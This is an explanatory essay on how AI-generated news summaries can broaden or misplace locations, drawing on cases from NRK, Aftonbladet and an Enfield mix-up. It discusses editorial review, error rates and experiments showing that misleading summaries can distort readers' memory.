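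A false statement needs a correction if somebody could have relied on it. People in Lille may throw away their tap water if they read "Tap water in France is unsafe to drink" in a summary. The correction should give both places: "An earlier version of this summary said that tap water was unsafe across France. The warning applies only to Lyon." If the note only mentioned an update, people in Lille would not learn that their water is safe.

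If the article neither supports nor contradicts the broader statement, the editor can restore the article's wording first and then check whether the statement was false. Editing a web page doesn't correct a phone notification that readers have already seen, so a serious mistake in a notification calls for a correction sent the same way.

Publishers can't edit a summary written by a browser or a chat assistant. They can report mistakes to the company that makes it, and put the exact place in the headline and first sentence of their own articles. Naming the place there might make a model more likely to keep it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The EBU and BBC argue in the foreword to their 2025 report that publishers need more control over whether and how assistants use their content.

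### How NRK and Aftonbladet review summaries

At NRK, journalists decide whether to use the AI tool, and some still write their own summaries. Those who use it enter the article's address before publication. The tool returns a summary and three suggested headlines: an ordinary one, one for search engines and a teaser for the front page. NRK's guidelines tell journalists to review the summary "line by line" and stress that the tool is not a fact-checker, one of its developers told the Reuters Institute in 2024. The headlines need the same check, especially the teaser, because many people will see it without opening the article.

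The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet began experimenting with ChatGPT in 2023 and built a tool that adds short summaries to its articles. Majid reports in *Swedish daily Aftonbladet finds people spend longer on articles with AI-generated summaries* that the first summaries were so accurate that the newspaper almost skipped the human check that company policy required. Then mistakes began to appear that the newspaper could not explain, and its deputy editor, Martin Schori, concluded that the check was crucial.

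A run of good summaries is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of a model's summaries contain an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct summaries in a row is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

Even if 3% of summaries contain an error, a trial of 100 has about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, a newsroom that publishes 50 summaries a day would print about ten wrong ones a week. The error rate can also rise after the trial if the model or the mix of stories changes, which is another reason to keep checking.

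Schori said that producing a summary took under 30 seconds, even with human verification. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, an editor can read 120 words in 30 seconds. That is enough time to read the summary, but not to check its places against a long article. Someone who has just written the article needs less time, but is also more likely to fill in a missing place from memory.

Neither newsroom's account gives the number of errors that journalists caught or missed. Both are more than two years old, and the models have changed since. More recent cases show that errors in AI text can still get past editors. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how the *New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Tobitt's list covers only mistakes that came to light, so it can't show how often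 editors miss one.

### Who bears the cost

True and false generalisations harm different readers. If a summary changes "a gas leak in Lyon" to "a gas leak in France", it is still true, but it is least useful to people in Lyon, who can't tell that the leak is near them. Changing "every school in Lyon closed" to "every school in France closed" makes the summary false. Parents in Lyon still learn that their schools closed, but parents in Lille may keep their children at home unnecessarily.

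Far more people live in the rest of the region than in the place itself. If a summary changes "Lyon" to "France" and 10,000 people from across France read it, only about 76 of them will live in Lyon, assuming readership is proportional to population. The others could worry about a gas leak that is nowhere near them, or think a school closure affects them when it doesn't. Most readers of a Lyon newspaper, however, live in Lyon. They may take "a gas leak in France" to mean a leak somewhere else, because they expect their local newspaper to name their city.

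The publisher can also pay for a mistake that it did not make. The BBC surveyed 2,000 people across the UK about AI assistants and news. Press Gazette gives these results on responsibility:

| Who should be responsible | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers, for ensuring that answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| The government or regulators, for setting and enforcing rules | 31% |
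| News providers, for content associated with their name | 23% |

Almost a quarter of respondents would hold a news organisation responsible for an error under its name, even if an assistant introduced it. But the question was about who should be responsible, and a reader could give that answer without trusting the publisher any less.

Many readers also have little reason to check summaries. In the same research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. A reader who later learns that the ban applied only to Toulouse may blame the newspaper named beside the summary.

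Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, warned that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing, which can discourage them from taking part in democracy. The EBU's counts of errors in assistants' answers did not test this prediction. There seems to be no published study of how broadened place names affect trust in a publisher.

### Can a wrong summary change what people remember?

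A September 2026 experiment suggests that a misleading summary can distort the memory of people who already knew the facts. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them either an accurate or a misleading AI-generated summary. The video was a 25-second animation made with *Grand Theft Auto V* game software, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

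About 330 people read a summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video. Those who read the accurate summary remembered key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read the misleading one. These figures come from *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, and Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives the same results in round numbers. The accurate summary may have refreshed people's memory, so the misleading one may not have caused the whole gap.

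The researchers also asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of the video and a nearly identical one. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. This failure rate doesn't apply to news summaries, because models summarise news from an article's text, which is an easier task.

The effect on memory is more relevant to news, but only for readers who already remember something about the event. Most people did not witness the events they read about, but they may remember an earlier article, and a summary could distort that memory. For example, someone who reads in the morning that schools have closed in Lyon, and gets a notification in the evening that schools have closed "in France", could later remember a national closure.

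An experiment with written reports is closer to this situation. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they report that errors in such a document can distort memory and perceptions of the incident. Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

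Broadened places may have a weaker effect than the errors in these experiments. "Schools closed across France" conflicts with the memory of a closure in Lyon, so it could replace that memory. A reader who remembers a gas leak in Lyon has no reason to change their mind after reading "a gas leak in France", because both can be true. They might still forget the city sooner if every later summary leaves it out.

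Both experiments are also relevant to the editor's check, because an editor is a reader too. Sim and colleagues point out that an AI's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to catch them. An editor who wrote the article yesterday and reads "France" in the summary today should therefore look for the place in the article and not rely on memory.

Labelling a summary as AI-written is a poor substitute for this check. SUN MEDIA reports that in Sim and colleagues' experiment, telling people that AI had written the summary made no difference to the distortion, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a related result for AI summaries placed beside user reviews. Participants said they relied more on the reviews, but the summaries often influenced them even when they had marked the summaries as unhelpful. The summaries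 were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. The notice on NRK's summaries and Apple's red warning correctly identify where the text comes from, but readers may still absorb a wrong place.

### A school in the wrong Enfield

Readers are more likely to notice a swapped place than a broadened one. *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American ...* (Tameez, November 2026) describes a story on the site London News North about a school that would become flats for older people in Enfield, which is a borough in north London. The story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper and to be about Enfield, Connecticut.

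People in north London know their local schools, and anyone who looked for this one would not find it. If the site had written "A school in the United States will become flats for older people", the sentence would have been true and nobody would have had reason to object, but readers would not have known which school it was.

The Enfield mistake may be harder to detect with software than by reading. The original article contains the word "Enfield", so a program that only matches names would miss the mistake. The story became false because it appeared on a site about north London. An editor who reuses an article from elsewhere should therefore check the state or country as well as the town's name.

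### Do summaries bring readers to the article?

Summaries would do less harm if they led people to the full article, where the exact place appears. Both Scandinavian newsrooms have data suggesting that they do. At NRK, readers who opened the summary box spent a median of 49 seconds on the page, compared with 25 seconds for those who did not. Most readers under 50 opened it, although the age figures cover only logged-in readers. For one article on the agreement to form a new Oslo city government, the share who opened the box rose to almost 60%.

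The overall share is less certain. The Reuters Institute gives it as 19%, but 359,000 openings out of 1.2 million page views is about 30%.

Aftonbladet found that people spent longer on articles with summaries than on those without. The newsroom was so surprised that it first suspected an error in the data. Schori thought people were more likely to read the rest of a story once they had a general understanding of it. Online News Association's *Sweden's Aftonbladet Built AI-Driven Editorial Tools and an Election Chatbot* reports that 43% of readers opened the summaries, and 53% of those aged 19 to 36, though elsewhere it gives an overall figure of 40%. Those who opened them spent more time reading the full articles.

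These comparisons don't establish that the summaries caused the extra reading. People who open a summary may already be more interested in the story, and editors may add summaries to longer or more important articles. At NRK, the 24-second difference is about the time it takes to read 100 words, so reading the summary could account for much of it. NRK's developers acknowledged they needed to do more research.

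The benefit also depends on where the summary appears. On NRK's site, the article is below the box, so a reader who wonders where in France the gas leak happened can scroll down. With a notification or an assistant's answer, the reader has to open the article separately, which most people don't do often. Even on a news site, a broadened place could cancel the benefit for the readers who need the article most. Somebody in Lyon has much less reason to open a story about a gas leak there if the summary gives the location only as France.

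A news site could test how generalisation affects readers by randomly showing some of them a summary with "Lyon" and others the same summary with "France", for stories where both are true. It would compare how often readers in Lyon and elsewhere open the article, then ask a sample of those who did how much they trust the publisher. For the survey, about 390 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Testing false generalisations on real readers would be unethical, so researchers would have to use invented articles and tell participants the truth afterwards.
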